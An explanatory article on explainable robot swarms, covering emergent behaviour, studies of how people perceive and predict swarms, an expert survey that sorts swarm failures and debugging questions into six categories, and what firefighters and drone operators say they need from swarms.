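# Explainable robot swarms and what operators want them to explain

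## Why does a robot swarm's behavior need explaining?

A robot swarm is a group of robots whose collective behavior arises from local rules and interactions, without a central controller. Each robot reacts to its neighbors and its own sensor readings, and together the robots form a pattern, such as gathering, spreading out or traveling as a group. Engineers call this emergent behavior because no single robot's rules contain the pattern. They want swarms for monitoring, tracking and search and rescue because a swarm can keep working after losing some robots and can grow without a redesign. However, the person in charge cannot find out what the swarm is doing by reading one robot's program. Since about 2020, researchers in a small field have studied what people want to know about a swarm and how a system could answer their questions.

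A very small swarm program shows the difficulty. In *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* (2014), Gauci, Chen and colleagues gave each robot a one-bit sensor that detects whether another robot is in its line of sight. The robots had no memory and did no arithmetic. Their controller (the rule that turns a robot's observations into its actions) made a robot turn on the spot if it saw another robot and back up along a circle if it didn't. The rule doesn't mention gathering, yet in 30 experiments with 40 physical robots, 98.6% of the robots ended up in one cluster. The same rule also gathered 1,000 robots in simulation.

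For one moving robot and one that stands still, geometry explains why this works. The moving robot backs around a circle of radius $R$, about 14.5 cm. Once per loop its sensor sweeps across the other robot, and it pivots until the other robot drops out of view. The pivot shifts the center of its circle a little closer. If $d$ is the distance from that center to the other robot, whose radius is $r$, the distance after the pivot is

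$$d' = \sqrt{d^2 - 4Rr}$$

With the real robots' dimensions, a distance of 50 cm shrinks to about 48 cm after one loop, and the robots meet within ten loops, which takes less than a minute and a half. Gauci and colleagues also proved that two moving robots always meet, but for larger groups they had only experiments and simulations.

There turned out to be a reason for that. Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021), in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation*, found starting positions from which more than three robots never gather. Put the robots in pairs, back to back, with gaps between the pairs. Every sensor now points at empty space, so every robot tries to back up, and the two robots in each pair block each other forever. Real robots do not get stuck like this, because their wheels slip and their collisions upset the balance of forces. So part of what makes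 the physical swarm reliable is slipping and jostling, which appear nowhere in the controller. Someone could hold the complete program, two lines long, and still be wrong about what the group will do. (Theorists of emergence disagree about what kind of gap this is.)

### Swarms, robot teams and light shows

"Multi-robot system" is a broader term for any group of cooperating robots, including groups that follow a central plan or individual goals. Walker's (2017) University of Pittsburgh dissertation, *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, contrasts swarms with systems whose robots have explicit goals, make plans and take on different roles. An operator typically cannot address one robot in a swarm, and cannot state the group behavior as a command. Walker adds that much of the research presented as using swarms actually uses a central planner, or methods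 that would not scale to large numbers of robots. The difference matters for explanation because if a planner sent a robot north, the plan should contain the reason, but a swarm has no plan to consult.

Drone light shows are the case that most often confuses people about what counts as a swarm. Hundreds of drones form a bird in the sky, and the result looks as coordinated as a flock of starlings, which react to each other without anyone directing them. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) reports that engineers tend to call the light show a swarm, while biologists and psychologists tend not to. Vega and Nowzari say it isn't one, because the drones take no action of their own in response to what they sense and are controlled from outside the group.

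An observer who has only a group's trajectories cannot work out what produced them, whichever definition of a swarm they use. Vega and Nowzari imagine six dots moving evenly around a circle. The dots might be parts of one rotating object, like ducks on a merry-go-round, or separate objects carried by the same current. They might also be robots that turn one way when a one-bit sensor detects a neighbor and the other way when it doesn't, or robots with a controller designed to hold a circle around a target. The positions over time can be identical in all these cases, but Vega and Nowzari count only the robots with the one-bit sensor as a swarm. Their standard is strict, and only four of the 13 published definitions they checked met all six of their conditions. Many researchers would also count robots that hold a formation by local rules.

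### What an operator needs to know

An operator is a person who supervises a swarm and can intervene. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, argue that swarms in safety-critical uses still need an operator because the swarm cannot do some tasks and robots fail. In their search-and-rescue example, one person schedules which clusters of robots search which areas, and another analyzes images of casualties.

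Operators control a swarm indirectly. The methods Walker lists include switching the swarm to another behavior, changing a parameter, altering the environment (with virtual pheromones, for instance), and steering a few leader robots that the rest follow. A swarm may need to settle after one command before the next one helps, which researchers call neglect benevolence. An operator who can't tell whether the swarm has settled can't tell when to act. The radio link also often has too little bandwidth to report every robot's position, so the operator may be working from a summary.

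Human-factors researchers say an operator needs situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. For a swarm over a disaster area, that could mean noticing that forty drones have stopped, understanding that they have lost contact with one another, and foreseeing that they will run out of battery before they finish the search. When a machine makes some of the decisions, the operator has to keep track of the machine as well. In *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management*, Barnes, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied a software agent that helps a person manage several robots. They concluded that operators need to be aware of the agent's intent, reasoning and predicted outcomes as well as the immediate environment.

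In this field, an explanation answers a question about why or how the swarm behaved as it did, or what resulted. The gathering robots can illustrate the main kinds.

- A plain why-question: why did this robot turn on the spot? Its sensor detected another robot.
- A contrastive question asks why one thing happened rather than another. Why did these four robots stay in two pairs rather than join up? In each pair the robots are pushing against each other, with their sensors facing away from everyone else.
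- A what-if question concerns a change that nobody has made yet. What if the sensors had a shorter reach? Gauci and colleagues tried this with 100 simulated robots scattered over a square ten meters on a side. Cutting the range from about 14 meters to about 4 made almost no difference, while at 1.4 meters the robots stayed nearly as scattered as they began.

Explanations also differ in scope. Following research on explaining AI in general, Naiseh and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which give the grounds for a single decision, from global explanations, which describe the system's overall logic. ("Local" here does not refer to the local rules that define a swarm.) The turning robot's sensor reading provides a local explanation of its turn. The formula for $d'$ is closer to a global explanation, though it holds only for a pair.

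### What people can tell by watching

People are good at seeing what a swarm is doing. *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) tested three common behaviors: rendezvous, where the robots gather at a point; flocking, where they align and travel together; and dispersion, where they spread apart. According to Walker's dissertation, 72 people recruited online watched 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots, some of which ignored their neighbors and moved at random. In the first video of each behavior, half the robots moved at random. After a right answer, that share rose halfway to 100% in the next video of the same behavior, and after a wrong answer it fell back toward 50%.

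On average, participants could still name the behavior with 85.38% of the robots moving at random, which leaves only about 300 robots following the rule. Rendezvous was easier to recognize than flocking or dispersion. Longer viewing clearly helped only with flocking, presumably because the robots take time to align in one direction. Several participants said they let their eyes go out of focus and waited for a pattern. With so few possible answers, a lucky guess can raise a participant's score, so the 85% is probably a little high.

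Six of the videos showed only random motion, and participants identified these correctly less often than any of the three behaviors. The comparison is slightly unfair because each behavior started at an easy noise level and the random videos had no easy version. Still, people sometimes reported order among robots that were moving independently. An operator who made that mistake would not notice that a swarm had stopped coordinating.

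People were much worse at predicting a swarm's behavior than at recognizing it. In a second experiment in the dissertation, 26 people watched 256 simulated robots for 30 seconds and drew on a touch screen the region where they expected the swarm to end up. Walker scored each drawing by its overlap with the true final region, calculated as the area shared by both regions divided by the total area they covered. Predictions averaged 65.8% for dispersion, 43.1% for rendezvous and 40.0% for flocking. Flocking predictions made in the first 15 seconds averaged only 25.4%. Rendezvous was hard to predict even though it was the easiest behavior to recognize. Some of that difficulty may come from the measure, because a gathered swarm covers a small area and a slight miss greatly reduces the overlap. Showing more data did not help, as predictions averaged 50.5% with a display of every robot's position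 and heading and 51.2% with a display of just two ellipses and a cross at the center. In terms of situation awareness, these viewers could often say what was happening but could not project it very far.

Both experiments showed the swarm from above on a flat screen. In *Toward the Legibility of Multi-robot Systems*, Capelli, Santos and Sabattini (2024) used virtual reality to put people on the ground with the robots. The 21 participants, all engineering students or researchers, stood in a space the size of a tennis court while 5 or 15 small wheeled robots drove toward one of several colored cubes. The participants had to say which cube the robots were heading for. In a second round, they also had to name the coordination objective, meaning how the robots were arranging themselves relative to one another: consensus (gathering at a point), formation (holding a shape) or coverage (spreading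 out to monitor an area). Participants had seen an example of each beforehand and could watch the examples again.

They identified the destination in 166 of 168 trials (98.8%) in the first round. They identified the coordination objective in 86 of 126 trials (68%), compared with about a third expected from guessing.

| Condition | Right answers on the coordination objective |
|---|---|
| Consensus | 37 of 42 |
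| Coverage | 28 of 42 |
| Formation | 21 of 42 |
| 5 robots | 36 of 63 |
| 15 robots | 50 of 63 |

Formation is easy to spot from above, but the shape mostly disappears when seen from a standing person's height. The shape also took a while to form. Surprisingly, 15 robots were easier to read than 5. (The article prints 18 right answers for coverage, but its totals only add up with 28.)

So people can identify coordination objectives, at least from a short list and after seeing examples. But two details of the set-up show how little this tells us about what causes the motion. First, Capelli and colleagues left a fourth controller, a version of coverage in which the area of interest moves, out of the naming task because preliminary tests showed that its different rules produced nearly the same motion as consensus. Second, the headset played back paths that the researchers had computed in advance,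 so even when participants correctly answered "consensus", the robots they saw were not reacting to anything or coordinating with each other.

A more recent project shows the same limit with physical robots. Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026), in *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, ran the same set of behavior programs on three swarms in public performances: tabletop robots, small drones and human-sized machines. In a behavior called Fireworks, the robots move outward from the group and back again. One cycle took 7.6 seconds on the large robots, 12.0 on the tabletop ones and 26.9 on the drones. The large robots finished a cycle sooner than the drones because a counter that advances once per control step triggers each change of direction, and the large robots ran 21 steps a second while the drones ran 5.9. The audience could not have worked this out from the motion.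 Imran and colleagues use the term "perceptual gap" for the difference between the organization that a swarm physically has and the organization that an observer infers. In their 54 audience questionnaires, perceived meaning, sympathy, hostility and comfort varied across the three swarms, but the swarms also differed in appearance, sound and staging, so the motion may not have caused the variation.

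When watching a swarm doesn't explain its behavior, reading its controller is of limited use. This is true even of a two-line rule, and many newer swarms run neural networks that learned their behavior by trial and error. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* that such black-box controllers offer little explanation of why a collective phase emerges or how the swarm passes from one phase to the next.

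### How the research began

Work on the problem began as research on transparency, which roughly means how much an operator can find out about an automated system while it runs. Adams, Chen and Goodrich (2018) raised the topic in a two-page conference paper, *Swarm Transparency*. Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams (2019) treated it more fully in *Transparency*, pointing out that earlier studies of human-swarm systems had assumed perfect communication. Real systems will not have it, because bandwidth is limited, emergent behavior changes with the environment, and one person cannot take in a large number of individual robots. They collected the factors that affect transparency in other human-machine systems and asked which would also apply to swarms. In a follow-up, *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) examined how displays affect the people who work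 with robot collectives. The vocabulary has never fully settled. In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues use transparency as the broader term, which includes explainability, interpretability and predictability.

In Britain the work was more practical. The University of Southampton's *Trustworthy human-swarm partnerships in extreme environments* project worked with partners and potential users to draw up use cases and requirements. It used algorithms to estimate the state of the swarm and recommend control actions to the operator, and tested a prototype in a user study. Its successor, *eXplainable Human-swarm Systems*, also at Southampton, aimed at a system that assesses how critical a situation is and then decides what to display, how, when and why. Building such a system requires knowing which questions the display should answer. Naiseh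 and colleagues found only a few earlier attempts at explaining swarms, none of which had established those questions, so they asked 26 swarm experts.

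## What do swarm experts ask when a swarm does something unexpected?

Naiseh and colleagues advertised an online questionnaire on two British mailing lists, one for people who work on multi-agent systems and one for people interested in trustworthy autonomous systems. Thirty-two people opened it. The team excluded four who had worked on swarms for less than a year and two who did not finish. Of the remaining 26, twelve were researchers, two were lecturers, six were PhD students and six worked in industry. Sixteen had one to five years of experience, and only four had more than ten.

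After some general questions about why swarms fail, the experts read a scenario that came from a workshop with 11 professional operators and designers of unmanned vehicles (Clark, Naiseh and colleagues, 2022, *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*). In the scenario, a hurricane has hit a settlement, and some people who did not evacuate are stuck under debris. A swarm of drones flies out to find survivors, assess their condition and advise where ground vehicles should go to collect them. The swarm suddenly stops on the way, and later it misses some of the casualties during its search.

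For these failures, the experts said why they thought the swarm had failed and what they would ask to debug it. The final part of the questionnaire covered the difficulties of getting explanations from a swarm.

### Six categories

The lead author sorted the answers into categories, which the team split, merged and revised over several meetings, ending with six. The examples below are lightly reworded.

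| Category | A cause that an expert suggested | A question that an expert would ask | Count as a cause | Count as a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The robots could not agree on some features of the casualty | What percentage of the robots agree? | 24 | 18 |
| Path planning | The swarm is trying to avoid obstacles | Is the route free of collisions? | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | Conditions in the environment limit the connection between robots | How accurate is the information that the robots exchange? | 19 | 6 |
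| Scheduling | Another cluster of robots should have detected this casualty | Why does this cluster have this task? | 14 | 8 |
| Hardware | The casualty is out of sensor range | What are the limits of the sensors? | 16 | 5 |
| Architecture and design | The swarm has not had enough training in such an environment | How did the designers choose the size of the swarm? | 5 | 6 |

The counts are of mentions, not experts, so the 24 for consensus does not mean that 24 of the 26 experts brought it up. The experts gave 100 causes and 57 questions in total. If these all came from the two failures, each expert gave an average of about two causes and one question per failure.

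Consensus ranks first in both columns. Many swarms make decisions without a leader. Each robot forms a view from its own sensors, shares it with its neighbors and revises it in light of theirs, until most of the robots hold the same view. The experts wanted to follow that process. One would ask how many robots had detected the casualties, and another which features of the casualty the robots agreed on. A third wanted to know whether the swarm was splitting into groups with different views, whether one view dominated, and how that view would evolve. A single percentage would not be enough for this expert, because if 60% of the robots classify a shape as a person, the share may be climbing toward full agreement, or two groups may have lost contact and settled on different answers. An operator should probably wait if the share is climbing and step in if the groups have lost contact.

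The experts named communication and hardware as causes about three times as often as they asked about them. Perhaps someone who suspects a weak radio link would test the link rather than ask the swarm about it. Architecture and design is the only category with more questions than causes, though the numbers there are tiny.

Most of the sample questions are about facts rather than reasons. Of the twelve debugging questions in the article's main table, only two begin with "why", and both concern scheduling. The others cover matters such as where the swarm is, how well its robots are synchronized, and how much bandwidth they have. The researchers picked these twelve examples, so they are not a random sample, but research on other robots shows a similar pattern. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports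 of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. Why-questions made up 9.8% of them, and the largest group, at 21.4%, concerned details of what the robot had done.

The percentage of robots that agree belongs to the first level of situation awareness, perceiving what is happening. It isn't strictly an explanation, because it gives no reason, but an expert who knows that half the swarm disagrees with the other half has a good idea of where to look for one. A system that answered only why-questions would leave out most of what these experts asked for in the examples.

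### Group, robot or designer

Consensus, communication and scheduling all concern relations among robots. One robot's log can show what it sensed and sent, but not whether the others agreed. Path planning mostly belongs with them because the experts were asking where the group was heading, although "avoiding obstacles" could equally describe one drone. Together the four categories account for 79 of the 100 causes and 46 of the 57 questions, so experts mostly think about the group when a swarm does something unexpected.

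Hardware questions mostly concern the single robot, whose sensor may have too short a range or deliver poor data. Architecture and design questions concern choices made before the mission. One expert asked about the response threshold function, which determines how readily a robot takes on a task as the need for it grows. Even a complete recording of the flight might not explain why the designers chose that function, so the answer would have to come from their notes, if they kept any.

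The categories overlap. Communication problems fall into three of them. A poor connection counts as communication, a question about bandwidth as hardware, and a limit on the number of links per robot as architecture and design. A shortage of robots counts as scheduling if it is suspected of causing a missed casualty, but a question about how the designers chose the number of robots counts as architecture and design.

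Real failures can also fall into more than one of these categories. Winfield (2008), a British roboticist, described on his blog an experiment in which ten robots had to reach a beacon together. Groups smaller than about five could not get there. A few seconds into the run, two robots' motors failed, but their electronics and software kept working. The other eight kept cooperating with them, so the two stationary robots acted as an anchor. After a while the eight overcame this and moved on toward the beacon.

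*Bugs with Features* (2025) describes the general mechanism by which one stopped robot can halt a whole swarm. Its neighbors do not recognize it as faulty and keep adjusting their motion to it, and their own neighbors adjust to them in turn.

Suppose this happened to the drones in the hurricane scenario. If the operator asked why the swarm stopped, "a motor failed" would be a correct answer in the hardware category, but it would not explain why the drones with working motors stopped too. The operator would also need to know that the rule for staying together treats a broken robot like a healthy one, which is a matter of design, and that the effect spread from neighbor to neighbor. A system that looked for the cause in one category at a time could give a true answer that still left the operator puzzled.

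A broken robot does not always hold up the others. In experiments with groups of 5, 10 and 20 robots, *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) found that a motor failure in open surroundings could severely hamper the faulty robot but have little or no effect on the rest. Faulty robots affected the others more when space was constrained or when the robots had to maintain links to a fixed point. So the same hardware fault could fully explain a stop in one place and be irrelevant in another.

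### When there is a plan to explain

Naiseh and colleagues modeled their approach partly on earlier work with experts on motion planners, which are programs that compute how a robot should move from a start to a goal without hitting anything. In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021) questioned 29 people with more than a year of experience with such programs. In one example, a robot had to get around a table to reach a shelf. The planner had returned one path although another was better, and the experts had to suggest why.

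Some experts blamed the method, saying the planner had too little time, started from a bad first guess or contained a bug. Others blamed the problem, such as an obstacle in the way or constraints that could not all be met at once. One answer was "because of chance". Some of the suggested explanations were pictures, such as a display of where the expected path would have hit something.

The researchers also asked how experts would identify the right cause. The usual procedure was to change something and solve the problem again. In another example, a planner had failed to find any motion. Brandão and colleagues ran it repeatedly, each time enforcing a different subset of the constraints. It succeeded once they removed the velocity limit and allowed the hand to end up 15 centimeters from its target. They concluded that the original target, the velocity limit and the ban on collisions were incompatible.

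*Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* (Brandão, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022), a later project with the same lead author, comes closer to swarms because it studies programs that compute paths for whole groups, such as the thousands of robots in a large warehouse. The researchers interviewed four experts from warehouse automation, mining and computer games, and used the interviews to draft a taxonomy and build three simple explanation programs. They then showed the draft taxonomy and the programs' output to ten more experts.

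One of the programs answers questions of the form "why does this robot take path Y and not path Z?" by changing the robot's priority. The planner multiplies each robot's cost by a weight before it calculates the overall cost. The explanation program raises or lowers one robot's weight and solves the problem again, until it finds the smallest weight at which path Z becomes the best choice. Suppose the overall cost is a sum, and path Z would save the robot two steps but add six steps in total to the other robots' paths. Path Z becomes the best choice once the robot's weight exceeds 3. The program's output explains that the robot's priority was too low and gives the priority it would have needed.

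Swarm experts and path-finding experts both asked why robots had stopped and why they took one route and not another. The path-finding experts also asked why a plan was not better, why one algorithm outperformed another, and why congestion always formed in the same area. Almost all their questions appear as why-questions, partly because Brandão and colleagues defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question and reworded whatever did not fit. For example, "What should I change to get this behavior?" became "Why did I not get this behavior?", with the necessary change as the answer. Naiseh and colleagues kept the swarm experts' questions about facts, so the two sets of questions differ less than they appear to.

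A bigger difference is that the planner has compared alternatives, or can be made to. When an expert asks why one robot waited for another, the answer may be that a priority order put the other robot first. *CE-MRS* (2024) develops contrastive explanations for multi-robot systems, which suit questions like why one robot got a task and another did not. The swarm experts asked similar questions about scheduling, such as why a cluster had a particular task. But if each robot took on the task when its own threshold was reached, no planner assigned it, and an accurate answer would describe how the robots ended up with it.

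The path planning category has the same problem. Naiseh and colleagues left out systems whose robots follow individual and group plans. Even so, one expert explained the stop by saying that the drones were charging their batteries "according to the initial plan". Others asked what metrics the swarm used to follow its route and why it had not taken a different one, but many swarms never compare routes. So 22 of the 100 causes and about a quarter of the questions fall into a category that may assume a plan that a swarm does not have. This is partly due to the scenario, in which the swarm has a destination and stops during what Naiseh and colleagues call the planning stage. Some of the experts may also have been used to systems with plans, because one of the mailing lists was for multi-agent systems in general.

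The questions are still reasonable. If experts ask why a swarm chose its route, operators probably will too, and a useful system would have to explain that no robot compared routes. Inventing a comparison afterward would answer the question but mislead the operator.

A plan makes a swarm's behavior easier to explain, but the explanation may not be satisfying. Most real path-finding problems are too big to solve perfectly, so companies use fast algorithms that find decent solutions. The path-finding experts pointed out that the true explanation will then often be about the algorithm. For example, a robot may take a detour because the program discarded the better option too early. Plans also go wrong when robots carry them out. If one robot breaks down or deviates slightly, others have to wait, and the delay spreads. One expert spoke of "a core event, or a core robot that causes a problem".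 Several questionnaire respondents explained behavior as this kind of chain of events, and Brandão and colleagues gave event chains their own category in the final taxonomy.

The anchored swarm is an example of such a chain. The six swarm categories cover the individual links but not the chain as a whole, and a category for the whole chain seems the most useful thing the swarm taxonomy could borrow. Tracing the chain is harder in a swarm, though, because there may be no plan to compare the robots' behavior against. In a warehouse, the plan shows where every robot should have been, so the first deviation from it is a natural place to look for the cause.

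### Cost, size and soundness

In the last part of the questionnaire, the experts named three difficulties in making swarms explainable. Explanations can reduce the swarm's performance, the complexity grows with the number of robots, and it is hard to ensure soundness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the system.

The experts asked what percentage of the robots agree, but answering that means collecting data from the robots, which uses battery power and bandwidth they also need for coordinating. The experts also often blamed failures on poor connections, which may keep the robots' reports from arriving and leave the system with the least data about the failures that most need explaining.

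Larger swarms make this worse because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of robots. Among $n$ robots there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 10 robots form 45 pairs and 100 robots form 4,950. Robots in a swarm interact only with their neighbors, which keeps the real number lower, but the neighbors change as the robots move. A complete account of these interactions would be far too long for one person to read during a rescue, so some researchers have experimented with filtering explanations.

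Large groups that do have a plan cause similar trouble. The path-finding experts said that problems with hundreds of robots are extremely hard to understand, and some said they had little intuition for what a good solution would look like. They also complained that explanations covered only two robots at a time, when they wanted to hear about all the robots that mattered to the outcome. A short explanation may therefore leave out the robots that caused the problem.

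Soundness is the difficulty people are most likely to overlook, since a false explanation can look as good as a true one. "The swarm stopped to avoid an obstacle" is short, clear and plausible, but it would be wrong if a dead motor was holding the swarm back. An operator who believed it would wait for the drones to get around an obstacle that isn't there. One of the motion-planning experts also wondered how people could trust an explanation to be valid. A motion planner can solve a changed problem, which tests the explanation directly. The closest equivalent for a swarm is to change one condition and run the swarm again in a simulator, as Gauci and colleagues did with the sensor range. The result is only as good as the simulator, which may leave out things like wheel slip.

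A correct explanation can still leave out the underlying cause. Brandão and colleagues told their experts that a planner had missed the better path because it had too little time, and that it would have found the path with more than 30 seconds. They had confirmed this by giving the planner more time, but three experts still objected that it did not explain why the path took so long to find. One of them called running time a symptom rather than a cause. "The robots could not agree", the most common type of explanation for the swarm's failures, has the same weakness, because it does not explain why they could not agree.

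Seven of the 29 motion-planning experts also suggested that an explanation should indicate what to change to get the desired result. Some of the causes that the swarm experts proposed would be easier to act on than others. An operator can respond to a shortage of drones in an area by sending more, if any are available, but can do little in the middle of a mission about a swarm that lacks training for the environment, except perhaps trust it less.

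### How much the counts can bear

The ranking of the six categories is less solid than the table suggests. The top two categories match the two failures suspiciously well. The sample answers about consensus concern casualties that the robots missed or disagreed on, while those about path planning mostly concern a swarm that stops on its way. The table combines both failures in each category's total, so we can't tell how much each total depends on one of them. If a third scenario had involved half the drones running out of battery early, scheduling or hardware might have come first.

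Other studies found that the prompt strongly affects how people respond. When Brandão and colleagues asked experts for typical reasons why planners fail, they mostly talked about the method, but when asked which explanations would be useful, they gave many answers about the problem, such as an object being too far away. Concrete examples then brought out explanations that neither question had. Wachowiak and colleagues saw a similar effect with household robots. After a written report, 36% of questions were about details of what the robot had done, compared with only 16% after a video, presumably because viewers had already seen the details.

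The coding adds more uncertainty. The swarm researchers discussed the categories as a team, but the lead author did the analysis, and they don't report having a second person sort the answers independently. Wachowiak and colleagues also relied on one main coder, but had a second person re-sort 96 of the questions. The two coders agreed on 79%, with a kappa of 0.77 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect). That is a good result, but they still disagreed on about one question in five. If a second coder of the swarm answers had moved three causes from consensus to communication, consensus would have dropped from first place to third. Its 18-to-14 lead among the debugging questions is only slightly more secure.

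Naiseh and colleagues built their taxonomy from a single round of answers and call it preliminary. The experts had no chance to correct it. Brandão and colleagues did show their draft taxonomy of path-finding questions to the ten questionnaire respondents, and four of them pointed out that it lacked a question about why the algorithm takes so long.

The question of why the swarm had failed also had no right answer. The experts saw drawings of a hypothetical swarm, so nobody could check whether its robots disagreed, had lost contact or were doing what they should. One expert thought the swarm had probably not stopped at all and was just avoiding obstacles, while another thought it was charging. The 24 mentions of consensus therefore show what experts suspect, not how often disagreement makes a swarm fail. A natural next experiment would be to replay a known fault and score the experts' guesses.

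None of this much weakens the list of categories, which is a reasonable first guess at what a swarm should record: the robots' views and how they change, positions and headings, the state of the radio links, who is doing which task, and the health of each robot. A designer who recorded all of this would be prepared for most of the sample questions, whichever category comes first.

The larger gap is between experts and operators. Naiseh and colleagues asked people who research and build swarms what they would ask to debug a failure, which is a developer's job. People with less experience may well ask other things. In the household study, 76 participants rated their experience with robots as low and 24 rated it higher. The less experienced group devoted 23.3% of its questions to details of what the robot had done, compared with 15.7% for the others, and 9.8% to the state of the surroundings,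 compared with 3.1%. The more experienced group asked more about potential problems and how the robot made decisions. These were ordinary people watching household robots, and only four of the 100 had ever programmed a robot, so the figures may not apply to professional drone operators. But they make it risky to assume that everyone would ask what a swarm researcher asks. Someone directing a rescue, for example, is unlikely to ask about a response threshold function, and knowing it would not tell them which building to search next.

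## What do the people who would operate swarms want to know?

Several research teams have talked to firefighters, search-and-rescue workers and drone pilots, mostly about how they work, what they would do with a swarm and what would make them trust one. Unlike Naiseh and colleagues, these teams did not set out to collect the questions a swarm should be able to answer. Participants asked for explanations only in passing, and much more often asked for pictures, positions and battery levels.

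### Imagining a swarm

Most of the participants had never operated a swarm and had to imagine one. When Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues (2020) wrote *Drone Swarms in Forest Firefighting*, they knew of no drone swarm in active operation. They held workshops with three unit commanders and five firefighters with drone training, from two Swedish fire departments that already flew single drones. The participants moved colored plastic cubes around a printed map to show how they fight a forest fire with their current drone, then how they would fight the same fire with a swarm.

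Bjurling and colleagues acknowledge that this method has a weakness, which human-factors researchers call the envisioned world problem. A new technology changes the work it enters, so people who describe what they would need are describing a job that may no longer exist once the technology arrives. Their ideas about the future are also vague and differ from person to person.

Opinions about swarms can change within a single meeting. Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues (2020), in *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics*, talked to 37 prospective users, 23 of them from fire and rescue services in Britain and Spain. Before the sessions, three of the 23 thought that "many" robots would be more useful for their work than one or a few. After the researchers explained swarm robotics and showed them some scenarios, ten thought so. That is a reasonable response to new information, but it means some of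 what the firefighters said about swarms probably repeated what they had just heard.

What people say about the work they already do is more solid, and the studies contain quite a lot of it.

### Pictures, positions and control

The Swedish firefighters use their drone first to find out exactly where the fire is and how big it is, then to look for access roads, water, and barriers such as rivers. The pilot and the commander assess how the fire will spread, and the commander makes a plan. While the crews fight the fire, the pilot stays close to the commander. To save the battery, the pilot lands the drone and sends it up again every 10 to 15 minutes, unless someone needs a continuous picture.

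They wanted much the same from a swarm, but more of it: an overview of the main fire, early warning of new ones, and a watch over the crews on the ground so that the fire could not surround them. Bjurling and colleagues used the workshops to develop a model in which the operator deals with the system at four levels: the whole swarm, a group within it, a single drone, and the payload (cameras, sensors and cargo). The operator moves between the first three levels but always uses the fourth. An operator who takes over one drone still has to know what the others are doing.

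Bjurling and colleagues concluded that a swarm is a way of putting cameras and sensors where the mission needs them, and they suggested making the swarm "transparent" to the operator. They mean that the operator should look through the swarm at the fire. Researchers on swarm transparency usually mean nearly the opposite, that the operator should be able to see into the swarm.

Other studies with emergency services reached similar conclusions. *Use case design for swarms of firefighting UAVs via mutual shaping* (2024) reports 18.5 hours of interviews about uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs) with 15 firefighters from around the world. The firefighters would use large drones to map vegetation before a fire, find hot spots and assess the damage afterward. Their most prominent idea was a swarm that patrols high-risk areas for long periods and attacks a fire within minutes of it starting. *Autonomous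 Drone Swarm Concept of Operations to Support Wildfire Management* (2026), a Finnish study, used seven expert interviews, a workshop and a feedback session to plan a swarm that would support fire brigades' situation awareness and help put fires out. *Challenges and Requirements in Multi-Drone Interfaces* (2023) describes three sessions with Denmark's emergency services, in which participants tried prototypes and helped design new ones. The issues that emerged were how to handle several video feeds, how to divide information among screens, how the team communicates and how to control the flight.

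None of these findings shows operators asking why a swarm did something. That may change if swarms begin to intervene as well as observe. People have little reason to question a swarm that photographs a hillside, but one that decides on its own to drop water will eventually drop it in the wrong place, and operators may then want to know why.

The workshop behind the hurricane scenario, run by Clark and colleagues, produced the most detailed list of what a swarm should report. The participants worked for defense or maritime organizations. In three hours online, three small groups each invented a mission, set out the system's limits and named what would affect their trust in it. One group planned a reconnaissance mission, another a delivery of medical supplies and the third a search for casualties. The researchers then combined the three missions into one and drew a diagram of who tells what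 to whom.

In the merged mission, the swarm tells its operator:

- where the drones are, what task they are doing and what they intend to do next
- how their batteries, connections and structure are holding up
- how uncertain they are about what an object is and where it is.

An analyst works alongside the operator and receives the positions of casualties and images of the scene. Either can ask for more information about an object or have the swarm take another picture. Both displays also show a "fog of war", presumably to mark areas the swarm knows little about.

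Almost everything on this list is status information. The drones' intentions come closest to an explanation, because they help the operator predict what comes next. One group did want its operator to be able to query a classification, such as the swarm's report that a shape is a person. The operator could be asking for a reason or for a better view, and the merged mission mostly provides the better view.

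Wanting control can look similar to wanting an explanation. Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues (2024), in *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, gave ten Swedish professionals from the police, sea rescue and other services two simulated searches of about ten minutes each. All had experience with single drones. The simulated drones followed a sweep pattern that the software had planned in advance, so they were not a swarm in the strict sense. When a drone's camera showed something that might be a person, one participant wanted to take manual control and stop the drone there. Someone who can do that has less need to know how the software reached its conclusion. Another wanted to begin the search in the area where a model of lost people's behavior put the highest probability. Some participants thought four or five drones would be more manageable.

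### When operators ask why

Clear requests for reasons come mainly from drone pilots talking about things going wrong. For *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, Parnell, Fischer and colleagues interviewed six men with 6 to 400 hours of drone flying. Each described a flight he remembered and answered questions about trust. At the end, the researchers asked about swarms, which none of the six had flown.

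One pilot gave a good example of a question about a swarm. If half the drones landed, the operator would need to understand that those drones were at the edge of the area and had landed as a precaution, while the rest were far enough away not to need to react yet. This question is contrastive (why did these drones land and not those?), and its answer concerns how a rule applies across the group. The same pilot imagined a standard procedure in which all the drones drop to the ground when they detect a crewed aircraft approaching, and said it would be "really disconcerting" to watch this without knowing what was happening.

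Another pilot had no interest in a swarm that was working properly. When something failed, he would want to know what the failed part and everything else were going to do. He said "as soon as something happens, you need to know what's going wrong", because then you can trust the system to deal with it or step in yourself.

The reason for a swarm's behavior matters because the operator's decision depends on it. If half the drones land, the map looks the same whether they are avoiding an aircraft or have a fault that is spreading. The operator should leave them alone in the first case, but may want to recall the other drones in the second.

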